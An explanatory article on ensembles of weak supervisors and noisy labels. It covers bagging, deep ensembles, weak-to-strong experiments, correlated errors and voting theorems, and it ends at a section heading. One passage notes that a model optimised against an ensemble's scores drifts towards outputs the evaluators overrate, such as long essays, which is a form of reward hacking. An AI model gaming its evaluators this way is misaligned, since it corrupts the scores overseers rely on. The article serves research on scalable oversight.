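# Ensembles of weak supervisors trained on noisy labels: robustness and uncertainty estimates

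## Weak supervisors, noisy labels and ensembles

An ensemble of weak supervisors combines the judgements of several people, rules or models that are each often wrong, in the hope that the combined judgement will be wrong less often. Machine-learning researchers use such ensembles when a model has to learn from whatever labels are available because correct ones are scarce, expensive or impossible for anyone to supply. The subject combines ensemble methods that statisticians developed in the 1990s with newer AI safety research on how people could supervise models more capable than themselves.

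In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had five small language models label answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. The questions came from SciQ, a collection of 13,679 exam questions in physics, chemistry, biology and other subjects, each with four possible answers. For the experiment, they were converted into yes-or-no items that each paired a question with one answer. The answer was correct in half of the items, so random guessing would score 50%. The five small models scored between 68.5% and 73.1%. Cui and colleagues then trained a larger model, with about seven times as many parameters, on these labels without giving it the answer key.

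Each of the five small models is a *weak supervisor*, a source of labels that does better than chance but is often wrong. A person in a hurry can also be a weak supervisor, as can a crude rule such as "reject any answer that shares no word with the question". The larger model is the *strong student*. A label can be a verdict, such as "correct", or a soft label, which is a probability that the answer is correct.

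*Label noise* is the difference between the supervisors' labels and the true ones. At 70% accuracy, about 1,500 of every 5,000 labels are wrong. The wrong labels may be scattered across all questions (random noise) or recur on a recognisable kind of question (systematic noise). A student could learn systematic noise as if it were part of the task.

The five supervisors form an *ensemble*, and each is a *member*. An *aggregation rule* combines their five outputs into one, and the choice of rule can determine whether an answer is accepted. Suppose the members put the probability that an answer is correct at 0.95, 0.90, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.40. The mean is 0.63, so averaging accepts the answer. A majority vote rejects it, because three of the five members are below one half. Taking the minimum gives 0.40, a cautious score that makes sense if accepting a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good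 one. A weighted sum could accept or reject the answer, depending on the weights. These can be fixed in advance or learned in training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) learns the weights of several weak models at the same time as the student's parameters.

Labels can also be combined in the training loss, without an explicit vote. In the simplest method that Cui and colleagues tried, the student is trained on all five labels for each question, and its loss (the penalty that training reduces) is a weighted sum of the penalties for each label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this is equivalent to training on the weighted average of the labels, provided that the weights add up to one, because the penalty is linear in the label. For example, five equally weighted hard labels that split three to two train the student exactly as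 a single soft label of 0.6 would.

### Several labellers, or several learners from one set of labels

People use the word "ensemble" for two arrangements that differ in where the errors come in.

In the science example, several supervisors label the data, giving each question five labels. If one supervisor makes a mistake, the other four labels may still be correct. The data then contain information that could help correct the mistake, whether or not the aggregation rule uses it well.

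The other arrangement trains several models on one set of noisy labels, with a single label for each question. If that label is wrong, every model trained on the question learns from the same wrong answer, and the models can differ only in how closely they fit it. Averaging can still help, because one model may fit the bad label closely while another follows the pattern of the surrounding examples and predicts the right answer. But no model has information about the question that the others lack, and a systematic error in the labels affects all of them.

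Another difference is that adding labellers requires finding more people, writing more rules or obtaining more models with some independent knowledge of the subject, whereas learners can be added by running the same training code again.

The two arrangements can also occur in sequence, which is partly why they get confused. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of a small GPT-2 model as weak supervisors, each on a different resample of one set of SciQ questions, with the dataset's own answers as labels. They combined the copies' answers to a second set of questions by majority vote ("hard voting") or by averaging probabilities ("soft voting"), and used the results as labels for a stronger student. The copies therefore learned from one label set before acting as labellers themselves, and the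 labels they produced reflected whatever they had in common from their shared architecture and data.

*DC-W2S* (2026), a paper on training models to judge reasoning in biology, distinguishes label aggregation from supervision transfer. Label aggregation means resolving conflicts between noisy labels, while supervision transfer concerns what a student model learns from imperfect labels. An ensemble can aggregate labels well without improving the student.

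### Bagging and deep ensembles

Two recipes for turning one labelled dataset into several different models recur throughout the subject.

Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, introduced the older method, bagging (short for "bootstrap aggregating"). Bagging draws N examples at random, with replacement, from a dataset of N labelled examples, so the resample contains some examples more than once and others not at all. It then trains a model on the resample and repeats both steps. Breiman used 50 resamples for classification and 25 for numerical predictions. The ensemble predicts a number by averaging the models' outputs, and a class by taking the one with the most votes.

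A full-size resample holds about 63.2% of the distinct examples in the original dataset. The reason is short. On any one draw, the chance of missing a particular example is 1 − 1/N. The draws are independent, so the chance of missing it on all N of them is

(1 − 1/N)^N

and this approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as N grows. The chance that the example turns up at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/N)^N → 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632.

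Since this holds for every example, a resample is expected to contain 63.2% of the original examples. The share is close to this limit even for small datasets, at 65.1% for ten examples and 63.4% for a hundred. Breiman reached the same number by noting that, for large N, the number of times an example appears follows a Poisson distribution with mean one. Under this distribution, about 37% of examples are absent from a given resample, another 37% appear once, 18% appear twice and 8% appear three times or more.

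Any particular wrong label is therefore missing from the training data of roughly one member in three, and appears at least twice in that of about one in four. The members' training sets also overlap heavily, since an example in one member's resample has a 63% chance of being in any other's.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2017, set out the recipe that most work on neural networks now follows. A *deep ensemble* does without resampling. Every network trains on the whole dataset. The networks differ because each begins from its own random starting weights and meets the examples in its own shuffled order. Training a neural network can end in many different solutions, and a different start usually leads to a different one. Five networks is the recommended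 default. For classification, the ensemble's output is the plain average of the members' probabilities:

p(y | x) = (1/M) × [p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)]

where x is the input, y a possible label and M the number of networks. For numerical predictions each network outputs a variance as well as a mean, and the variance of the ensemble is the average of the members' variances plus the spread of their means.

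The resampling was dropped because it leaves each network with only 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks generally do better with more data. Breiman needed resampling to make the ensemble members differ, because he worked mostly with decision trees, which have no random starting weights to vary.

The methods also had different aims. Breiman wanted accuracy, while Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wanted reliable probabilities, and chiefly *calibration*, which means that about 80% of the predictions a model makes with 80% confidence should be correct. To encourage this, they train each network with a proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy, which is a measure of error whose expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. They also describe an optional step that trains the networks on inputs altered slightly to increase the networks' error, so that predictions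 change smoothly between nearby inputs.

When labels are noisy, a proper scoring rule moves each network's predictions towards the probabilities of the labels it is trained on. If supervisors mark a certain kind of wrong answer as correct 80% of the time, a network that assigns these answers an 80% probability of being correct is perfectly calibrated to the supervisors, even though the answers are all wrong.

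### The weak-to-strong set-up

Much of the recent evidence on weak supervisors comes from the experimental design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The paper addresses a problem that does not yet exist in full, in which people must supervise models whose work they cannot reliably judge. To study it, the experiments use a small model in place of the person and a larger model in place of the superhuman system.

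1. Train a small model on true labels, then have it predict the labels of examples it has not seen. The small model is the weak supervisor and its predictions are the weak labels.
2. Train a large model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its performance is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with perfect supervision.

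For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, keeping related items (such as two questions about the same passage) in the same half. They train the supervisor on one half and use it to label the other. The supervisor therefore cannot have memorised the answers to the items it labels, and its mistakes come from its lack of ability.

The score for the student is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

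PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 80%. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. A student that reaches only 65%, below its supervisor, scores −0.25. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* still uses PGR, in an experiment where a Qwen model with half a billion parameters teaches one with four billion.

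With several supervisors, PGR no longer has one obvious baseline. Cui and colleagues compute it separately against each weak model and report the average. With their ceiling of 89.8%, a student at 80% would score 0.54 relative to the worst of their five supervisors and 0.41 relative to the best. Another option is to treat the combined label as the supervisor, but then a better ensemble can lower the score. If a vote raises the accuracy of the labels from 70% to 76% while the student stays at 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student's PGR drops from 0.5 to 0.29. For comparing ensembles, the student's plain accuracy is therefore often the safer measure.

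Burns and colleagues argue that a student can do better than the weak labels it learns from because a large model has already picked up a good deal about the task from its earlier training on text, so the labels may only need to indicate the task rather than teach it. The student may instead learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Which of the two happens depends partly on the kind of mistakes. A weak model's mistakes depend on the content of the question, and Burns and colleagues consider them much harder to deal with than errors scattered uniformly over the data.

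They also list two ways in which the design may overstate the student's performance, and both apply to an ensemble of weak models too. First, future models will probably represent human judgment in detail, which would make human errors easy to imitate, whereas today's large models may have no existing representation of how a small model errs. Second, today's models learn from text with many examples of people performing these tasks well, and such examples may not exist for tasks beyond human ability.

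### Three premises

The case for using an ensemble of weak supervisors rests on three claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

*The members' errors partly cancel.* If five supervisors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than a single supervisor. Real ensembles fall between these cases, depending largely on the error correlation, which is the extent to which members go wrong on the same examples.

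*Disagreement tracks the error that remains.* Some verdicts are still wrong after the vote. The premise is that wrong verdicts are more common when the vote is three to two than when it is five to nothing, so someone with time to check 200 answers should start with the close votes. This claim is in some tension with the previous one, because voting removes mistakes that only a minority of members make, and disagreement would have exposed those mistakes. The remaining errors include the ones that every member shares, and on these the vote is unanimous.

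Cleaner labels from an ensemble are usually used to train another model, which may not keep the benefit. That model may be a strong student or a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score another model's outputs. A student gains little from the removal of scattered errors it would have ignored anyway. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) ties the improvement of a student trained by a single supervisor to the part of the supervisor's labels that the student fails to reproduce, and leaves open whether the gains from several different weak models could add up. Optimising against an ensemble's scores is a harsher test than learning from its labels. A model rewarded for high scores will drift towards outputs the ensemble overrates, including kinds that were too rare in the original data to affect its measured accuracy.

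## How correlated errors limit what an ensemble gains

When an ensemble averages its members' numerical scores, a short calculation shows exactly how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging. Members' accuracies and pairwise correlations don't determine the accuracy of a majority vote, so two ensembles can match on both and one can still be right far more often than the other.

### The variance of an average

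Suppose J members each score the same set of answers. A member's error on an answer is its score minus the score the answer deserves. Assume for now that each member's errors have mean zero and variance σ² over the set, and that the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here there are J variances of σ², and J(J − 1) ordered pairs with an average covariance of ρσ². Turning the sum into a mean divides its variance by J², so

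Var(mean error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

This variance is σ²/J if the errors are uncorrelated, so nine members have a ninth of the variance of one. If the errors are identical (ρ = 1), it stays at σ² and nine members are no better than one. For correlations between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as the ensemble grows, but the second rises towards ρσ², so adding members cannot reduce the variance below ρσ².

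The *effective number of members* is the number of uncorrelated members whose average would vary as much as the actual one. Setting the variance above equal to σ²/J_eff gives

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

For any positive ρ, this approaches 1/ρ as J grows and never exceeds it.

| Average correlation ρ | 5 members | 9 members | 100 members | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
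| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, an ensemble needs 21 members to get within 10% of the ceiling, and those 21 are equivalent to three uncorrelated ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applies the formula to nine language models that act as judges, with an average correlation of 0.391, and finds them equivalent to 2.18 uncorrelated judges.

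Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, trace the formula to the "design effect" that the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965, which measures how much information a survey loses when its respondents resemble one another. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

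An ensemble with negatively correlated errors would do better than one with independent errors, because one member's overestimate would tend to offset another's underestimate. In a large ensemble, however, the average correlation can be only slightly negative. Among J members it cannot fall below −1/(J − 1), which is −0.125 for nine members, because a lower value would make the variance of the mean negative.

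### Shared and member-specific error

The ceiling has a simple explanation if each member's error is the sum of two parts:

e_j = c + u_j

Here c is the *shared error*, which is the same for all members on a given answer but varies between answers, and u_j is the *member-specific error*. Suppose these parts are independent of one another. The average of J copies of c is c, so averaging reduces only the member-specific part:

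Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

The correlation between any two members' errors is the shared fraction of the variance, Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u)). The floor of ρσ² is therefore the variance of the shared error. If each member's error has a variance of 100, of which 30 is shared, averaging ten members reduces the variance to 37, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 30.07.

So far the errors have averaged zero. If every member also overrates every answer by a constant b, the mean squared error of the ensemble becomes

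b² + Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

and adding members again reduces only the last term. Correlation gives no warning of this bias, because calculating a correlation starts by subtracting each member's average error. Imagine essay markers who are all five points too generous, and whose marks otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of ten points. Their errors have a correlation of zero, so the effective number of members grows without limit. A hundred markers reduce the mean squared error from 125 to 26, nearly all of which is the bias, and their average mark is still five points too high.

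Whether such a bias matters depends on how the scores are used. Adding five points to every essay's score leaves their order unchanged, so it does no harm if the goal is only to find the best one. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab separate constant offsets from shared errors that vary between answers. But if all the markers overrate long essays, a worse essay can score highest, and a system that searches for high-scoring answers is likely to find long ones.

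### Error and disagreement on a single example

The variance formula describes behaviour over many examples and depends on assumptions about the errors. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved an identity that holds for each individual example, whatever the members' errors are.

Let t be the true value, f_j the prediction of member j, and m the mean of the predictions. A member's distance from the truth is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth. Squaring this gives

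(f_j − t)² = (f_j − m)² + 2(f_j − m)(m − t) + (m − t)².

Now average over the members. The middle term vanishes, because m − t is the same for every member and the deviations f_j − m add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

(m − t)² = average of (f_j − t)² − average of (f_j − m)².

The squared error of the ensemble's mean prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement, which is the variance of their predictions around that mean. The same proof works for a weighted mean if the weights add up to one and are also used to compute the average error and the disagreement.

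For example, suppose the true value is 10 and three members predict 8, 13 and 12. Their mean is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The members' squared errors are 4, 9 and 4, which average 5.67. Their squared distances from the mean are 9, 4 and 1, which average 4.67. The difference, 5.67 − 4.67 = 1, equals the squared error of the mean.

Disagreement cannot be negative, so the squared error of the mean prediction is never larger than the members' average squared error. It can be larger than the best member's, however. If the true value is 10 and the members predict 10, 13 and 13, the mean is 12 and has a squared error of 4, while the first member has no error.

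The identity also shows why disagreement between members does not reveal an error they all share. Adding 5 to each of the original predictions gives 13, 18 and 17. The squared error of the mean rises from 1 to 36, but the disagreement stays at 4.67 because the distances between the members have not changed. Someone who saw only the predictions could not tell which set had the larger error.

With the equal variances assumed earlier, the members' average squared error over many examples is σ², and their expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. Subtracting the disagreement from the squared error recovers the variance formula.

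More disagreement among members improves an ensemble if the average member stays equally accurate, but changes that increase disagreement often make the members individually worse. Krogh and Vedelsby, for example, trained five small networks to approximate a square wave from 200 examples. Withholding a different 40 examples from each network should have made the networks disagree more, but the ensemble's error was the same as when every network trained on all 200. In other set-ups, they found that withholding examples could help or hurt.

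### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

A vote needs its own analysis because its result is either right or wrong, whatever the margin. The classic result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives four conditions: the group chooses between two options by simple majority, each voter is more likely than not to be right, all voters are equally likely to be right, and they vote independently. Under these conditions, any odd-numbered group of three or more voters is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

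If nine independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90.1% of the time. In a very large group, almost exactly 70% of the votes would be correct, so the majority would almost certainly be right. Majority voting lowers accuracy when independent voters are usually wrong. If each is right 30% of the time, a majority of nine is right only 9.9% of the time.

Real ensembles violate the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that keeping voters apart does not guarantee independence, because people who never communicate may still rely on the same misleading witness. Anything that influences several votes at once, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking about the problem, can make them wrong together.

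Suppose that all nine voters fail on the same 20% of items and are each right 87.5% of the time on the rest, independently of one another. Each voter's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 87.5% = 70%, as before. The majority is right on 99.8% of the easier items but always wrong on the other 20%, so its overall accuracy is about 79.8%. Adding more voters that fail on the same items could not raise it above 80%.

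| Voters, each 70% accurate | Independent | Same blind spot on 20% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% |

The two columns are close for three voters, so a gain at that size is poor evidence that adding more voters will keep improving the ensemble.

A shared blind spot matters even if voters are wrong only slightly more often than right on the items it affects. Suppose voters are right independently 95% of the time on half of the items and 45% of the time on the other half, so each is 70% accurate overall. A majority vote of nine is almost always right on the first half but only 38% of the time on the second, because voting amplifies a slight tendency towards the wrong answer. The vote's overall accuracy is 68.9%, lower than a single voter's, and it falls towards 50% as the group grows.

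The encyclopedia entry describes a jury theorem that allows for such cases. It assumes that votes are independent once the shared circumstances of an item are fixed, and lets the voters' accuracy vary with those circumstances. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of items on which voters are more often right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time. That gives 80% for the blind spot and 50% for the split test. The theorem also guarantees that each enlargement helps if, for any margin, the voters' accuracy is above 50% by that margin at least as often as it is below 50% by the same margin. The split test breaks this condition, since accuracy is 45% on half of the items and never 55%.

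This also makes Condorcet's original theorem hard to apply. Votes look independent only after we account for everything that influences them jointly, including misleading evidence. But once we separate out the cases with misleading evidence, voters are no longer better than chance in every case. Independence and competence are therefore rarely plausible under the same description of the votes, though each is plausible under some description.

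Real items seldom divide cleanly into easy and hard. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a smoother model in which each member has a hidden score for every item, made up of a shared component for the item's difficulty and a component of its own. The member errs if the score falls below a threshold. Both components follow normal distributions, and ρ is the correlation between the members' hidden scores. If each member is right with probability α, the error of an infinitely large ensemble is

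Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The remaining errors are the items so difficult that members are more likely than not to be wrong. For members with 70% accuracy, the ceiling on the ensemble's accuracy is about 95% when ρ is 0.1, 83% when it is 0.3 and 77% when it is 0.5. Even the best possible aggregation rule cannot beat this limit in their model.

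### Why pairwise correlation does not settle the matter

The two examples above show that the correlations between pairs of members' errors are not enough to predict the accuracy of their vote. The correlation between two voters' errors is 0.58 in the blind-spot example and only 0.30 in the test with two halves, yet the vote is less accurate in the second case, at 68.9% against 79.8%.

An even starker case is an ensemble of three members that are each wrong half the time, where no two members' errors are correlated. The majority vote is right when at most one member is wrong.

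- Let the number of wrong members always be even. Either none is wrong or exactly two are, and the four possible patterns (all right, or one of three pairs wrong) are equally likely. The majority is right only in the first pattern, so its accuracy is 25%.
- Without any constraint, the three members are independent and all eight patterns of right and wrong are equally likely. The majority is right in four of them, or 50% of the time.
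- Let the number always be odd. Either one member is wrong, in any of three ways, or all three are. With these four patterns equally likely, the majority is right 75% of the time.

In every case, the errors of any two of the three members look like independent coin tosses, so knowing that one member is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. But when the number of wrong members is always even or always odd, knowing whether two of them are wrong determines whether the third is, and pairwise measurements cannot detect this dependence.

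These three distributions are artificial, but the problem also affects members who do better than guessing. Kaniovski calculated the lowest and highest majority accuracy that three voters could have, given their individual accuracies and pairwise correlations. For voters who are each right 75% of the time and uncorrelated in pairs, the range is 81.3% to 93.8%, with full independence giving 84.4%. With a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the range is 70% to 90%, so the majority vote could be anywhere from five points less accurate than a single voter to fifteen points more accurate.

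A full description of how members' errors depend on each other needs correlations among triples, quadruples and larger subsets, up to the whole group, as well as pairs. Nine members have 502 such coefficients, of which only 36 are pairwise, and the higher-order ones take a lot of data to estimate. In practice people assume a pattern for them, and that assumption can change the conclusion about the vote's accuracy. Kaniovski proves that if all the higher-order correlations are zero, positive pairwise correlation makes a vote of competent members less accurate. He also constructs a different family of distributions with the same pairwise correlations, in which the vote's accuracy does not depend on those correlations.

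The effective number of members has the same limitation, because it describes the variance of an average and does not convert directly into the accuracy of a vote. The nine voters with the blind spot have an effective number of 1.6, but their vote is slightly more accurate than that of three independent voters. The effective number is also a poor guide to how often all members are wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 models in a pool failed together on 3.3% of a mixed set of questions, while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlation predicted 0.11%. The paper calls this simple comparison overstated, and the observed rate rests on 16 questions.

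### When another member helps

For an average, the effect of a new member depends on its own error and on how that error moves with the ensemble's. Let V be the variance of the current ensemble's mean error, s² the variance of the new member's error and k the covariance between the two. An equal-weight average of all J + 1 members has variance

(J²V + 2Jk + s²) / (J + 1)².

This is smaller than V if

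s² + 2Jk < (2J + 1)V.

A new member can therefore be much less accurate than the others and still help, as long as k is small. For example, four members with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 between each pair give a V of 0.70. Adding a fifth member of the same kind reduces the variance to 0.68. Adding one with a variance of 1.5 but no correlation with the others reduces it to 0.51. But if that less accurate member has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, the variance rises to 0.74.

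Equal weighting can give a useful member so much weight that it makes the ensemble worse. If the weights can vary, adding the member with a small positive weight helps whenever k, the covariance between its error and the ensemble's, is less than V, the ensemble's error variance. Otherwise its best weight is zero, unless negative weights are allowed. Krogh and Vedelsby likewise note that a member can be so inaccurate, or so closely correlated with the rest, that it should be left out. For example, if two members' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the less accurate member's best nonnegative weight is zero once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5.

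Members are best added to a voting ensemble in pairs, to avoid ties. If two independent supervisors with 60% accuracy are added to one with 90% accuracy, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. The two weaker supervisors outvote the better one whenever they both disagree with it, and in those cases they are usually wrong. Each would need an accuracy above 75% to improve the result. This is consistent with Condorcet's theorem, which assumes equally accurate voters.

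Low correlation can make up for lower accuracy. If three copies of a supervisor with 80% accuracy vote, the majority is also right 80% of the time, because the copies always agree. Replacing two of the copies with supervisors that are only 70% accurate, but whose errors are independent of the first's and of each other's, raises the majority's accuracy to 82.6%.

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if all errors are independent, the best ensemble of a given size consists of the most accurate models. A less accurate model can therefore be a better choice only if errors depend on one another. In their example, a medical question about transport along nerve fibres, four models from different families with an average accuracy of 72% reached the right answer by three votes to one, while an ensemble made up largely of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% got it wrong. One question is weak evidence,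 since even a much better ensemble will do worse on some questions. Stronger evidence comes from two question-answering datasets and a set of film reviews, where a selection method that accounts for dependence outperformed picking the same number of models by accuracy alone.

Correlation does not always impose a ceiling. The limit of 1/ρ assumes that the average correlation stays the same as the ensemble grows, as it does when every new member resembles the old ones. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a large group can still converge on the right answer under a suitable voting rule, despite substantial correlation among some voters, if the average covariance between voters becomes small. For the average covariance to shrink in an ensemble, new members would have to keep bringing new sources of error.

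Members with different errors improve an ensemble only if the aggregation rule lets them change its output. If nine members give the same wrong answers on some items, a tenth that answers those items correctly is outvoted nine to one. Correcting the output would require ten such members under a simple majority vote, or a rule that gives the tenth member more weight on the items where the others fail.

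## Which label noise averages out and which every member learns

When several members train on the same labels, whether they learn a mistake depends mostly on how similar examples are labeled. Correct labels on those examples easily outweigh a single wrong one, but if similar examples are mislabeled the same way, the members tend to learn the mistake as part of the task.

### Random, class-dependent and systematic noise

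Random noise, such as an annotator occasionally pressing the wrong key, affects every example with the same probability. The probability of class-dependent noise depends only on the true label. For example, annotators may misread 7s more often than 3s, but they misread a neat 7 as often as a messy one. Systematic noise, also called example-dependent or instance-dependent noise, depends on the example itself.

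Researchers usually add the noise themselves, since they need the true labels to measure its effect. In *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus*, Lee and Chung (2019) used several kinds of noise to corrupt the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Symmetric* noise moves a fixed share of labels to other classes at random. *Asymmetric* noise is class-dependent and moves each affected label to the next class in the list. *Semantic* noise is systematic. To create it, they trained several networks on the clean labels, picked the images on which the networks disagreed most, and gave each one its most plausible wrong label. For example, an unusual picture of a cat might be labelled a dog.

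### Why random flips leave the best classifier unchanged

Consider a yes-or-no task, and let q be the probability that the correct label for a given input is "yes". If every label flips with probability f, the probability of seeing "yes" in the noisy data is

q′ = (1 − f)q + f(1 − q),

which rearranges to

q′ − ½ = (1 − 2f)(q − ½).

If f is below one half, the factor 1 − 2f is positive, so q′ and q lie on the same side of one half. The best possible classifier picks the likelier label for each input, so it makes the same choices with noisy labels as with clean ones.

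Random label noise shrinks the margin between "yes" and "no". If 40% of labels flip, a "yes" probability of 90% falls to 58%. Among nine labels for nearly identical inputs, "yes" would have a majority 99.9% of the time before the flips and only 69% after. This makes the right rule harder to find in a limited dataset, but more data or less sensitive learners can make up for it.

Similarly, the mean of numerical labels stays at the true value if their errors average zero for every input. Anteneh (2026), in *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data*, tested this case with an ensemble of ten networks that use the time gaps between detected photons to estimate the mismatch between a laser's frequency and that of a quantum system. Anteneh added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.52 to the training labels and tested the networks on mismatches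 from 0 to 2.1. The ensemble was more accurate than a single network for most values, and its estimates generally varied less. Labels from an instrument that read too high over part of the range would be a harder test, because all ten networks would be trained toward the same wrong values.

Class-dependent noise can move the boundary between classes. Suppose "yes" labels flip with probability a and "no" labels with probability b. Then

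q′ = b + (1 − a − b)q.

If a is 0.4 and b is zero, q′ exceeds one half only when q is above 0.83. The best classifier for the noisy labels therefore answers "no" when q is between 0.5 and 0.83, although "yes" is the better answer. For clear-cut inputs, with q close to 0 or 1, it still gives the better answer as long as both flip rates are below one half.

With more than two classes, the true class has to remain the most common label for the noise to average out. If 45% of the labels in a ten-class task move to random other classes, the true class keeps 55% and each wrong class gets 5%. If they all move to the next class, that class gets 45%, and in a small sample it can easily outnumber the true class.

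Systematic noise can make the wrong label the most common one in a region of the data. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong in a task where every example has one clear answer. If the errors fall at random, the best classifier for those labels can still be right every time. If they all fall in a region that holds 12.5% of the examples, 80% of the labels there are wrong, so the best classifier for those labels gets the entire region wrong and its accuracy is 87.5%. More labels from the same source only make each member more confident in the wrong rule.

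### One wrong label among its neighbours

Voting may not correct even randomly flipped labels if every member learns from the same dataset. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the label of the closest training example, so a single wrong label produces wrong answers for every input closest to it. Bagging with full-size resamples does not help, because about 63% of the members have the wrong label in their resample and predict it for those inputs. A large ensemble therefore gives the same wrong answer as the unbagged classifier.

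Smaller resamples solve the problem. A resample r times the size of the dataset contains a given example with probability 1 − e^(−r), which is below one half when r is less than ln 2, or about 0.693. Most members' resamples then lack the nearest example, so their answers come from one further away. A member uses the second-nearest example when its resample contains that example but not the nearest, and so on outwards. Together, the k nearest examples determine a share 1 − e^(−rk) of the votes.

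| Resample size | Votes decided by nearest example | By second nearest | By third nearest | Nearest labels that must all be wrong to win the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 23% | 9% | 1 |
| 50% | 39% | 24% | 14% | 2 |
| 20% | 18% | 15% | 12% | 4 |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 7 |

The last column assumes two classes, a large ensemble and correct labels further out. It shows that the ensemble outvotes isolated wrong labels at any resample size below 69%, but a cluster of wrong labels can still win the vote when the resamples are small.

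Hall and Samworth (2005), in *Properties of bagged nearest neighbour classifiers*, proved that for large datasets, bagging improves the nearest-neighbour classifier if the resamples are smaller than 69% of the dataset, or smaller than 50% when drawn without replacement. With larger resamples, the bagged and unbagged classifiers have the same error rate in the limit.

Decision trees follow a similar rule if they grow until they fit every example in their resample. *Improving the Robustness of Bagging with Reduced Sampling Size* (Sabzevari, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez, 2014) tested ensembles of 500 such trees after flipping up to 20% of the training labels at random. The resamples ranged from 20% to 120% of the size of the dataset. The ensembles reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, when resamples were 80% or more of that size. At 60% or less, they began to predict different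 labels for training examples whose given labels conflicted with those of nearby examples.

On a medical dataset for predicting diabetes, flipping 20% of the labels raised the error of standard bagging from 24.6% to 29.2%. When each resample was only 20% of the size of the training set, the error rose from 23.8% to 25.5%. On the other dataset, which was synthetic, the error rose from 19.1% to 23.0% with full-size resamples and from 17.8% to 21.6% with small ones. This is weaker evidence that small resamples protect against label noise, because their advantage was much the same with clean labels as with noisy ones. Sabzevari and colleagues point out that wrong labels close to the true boundary between classes are hard to correct this way, because their neighbours belong to both classes.

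### Why boosting suffers more than bagging

Boosting also combines many simple models, but trains them in sequence, with each new member concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. This works well if those examples are correctly labeled but difficult, but if their labels are wrong, the later members concentrate on fitting the wrong labels.

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, adjusts the weights after each round so that the examples the latest member got wrong carry half of the total weight. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the first member learns the true rule, so it disagrees with the given labels on exactly those 10%. AdaBoost then makes each mislabelled example count nine times as much as a correctly labelled one, and the next member trains on data in which wrong labels carry as much total weight as right ones. The increase compounds when less accurate members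 keep disagreeing with the same label. If each member has a weighted error rate of 30%, an example whose label five members in a row disagree with ends up with 69 times the weight of one whose label they all match. Bagging, by contrast, gives every example the same expected weight in every resample.

Thomas Dietterich compared bagging and boosting on decision trees in 2000. Boosting was more accurate when the labels contained little noise, but bagging was much better when he added a substantial amount. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio later proved that a broad family of boosting methods, including AdaBoost, is vulnerable to random label noise. For any noise rate above zero, there is a simple dataset that these methods learn well from clean labels but classify no better than chance when trained on noisy ones. This is a worst case, and noise may harm boosting far less on ordinary datasets.

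### Neural networks learn the pattern before the mistakes

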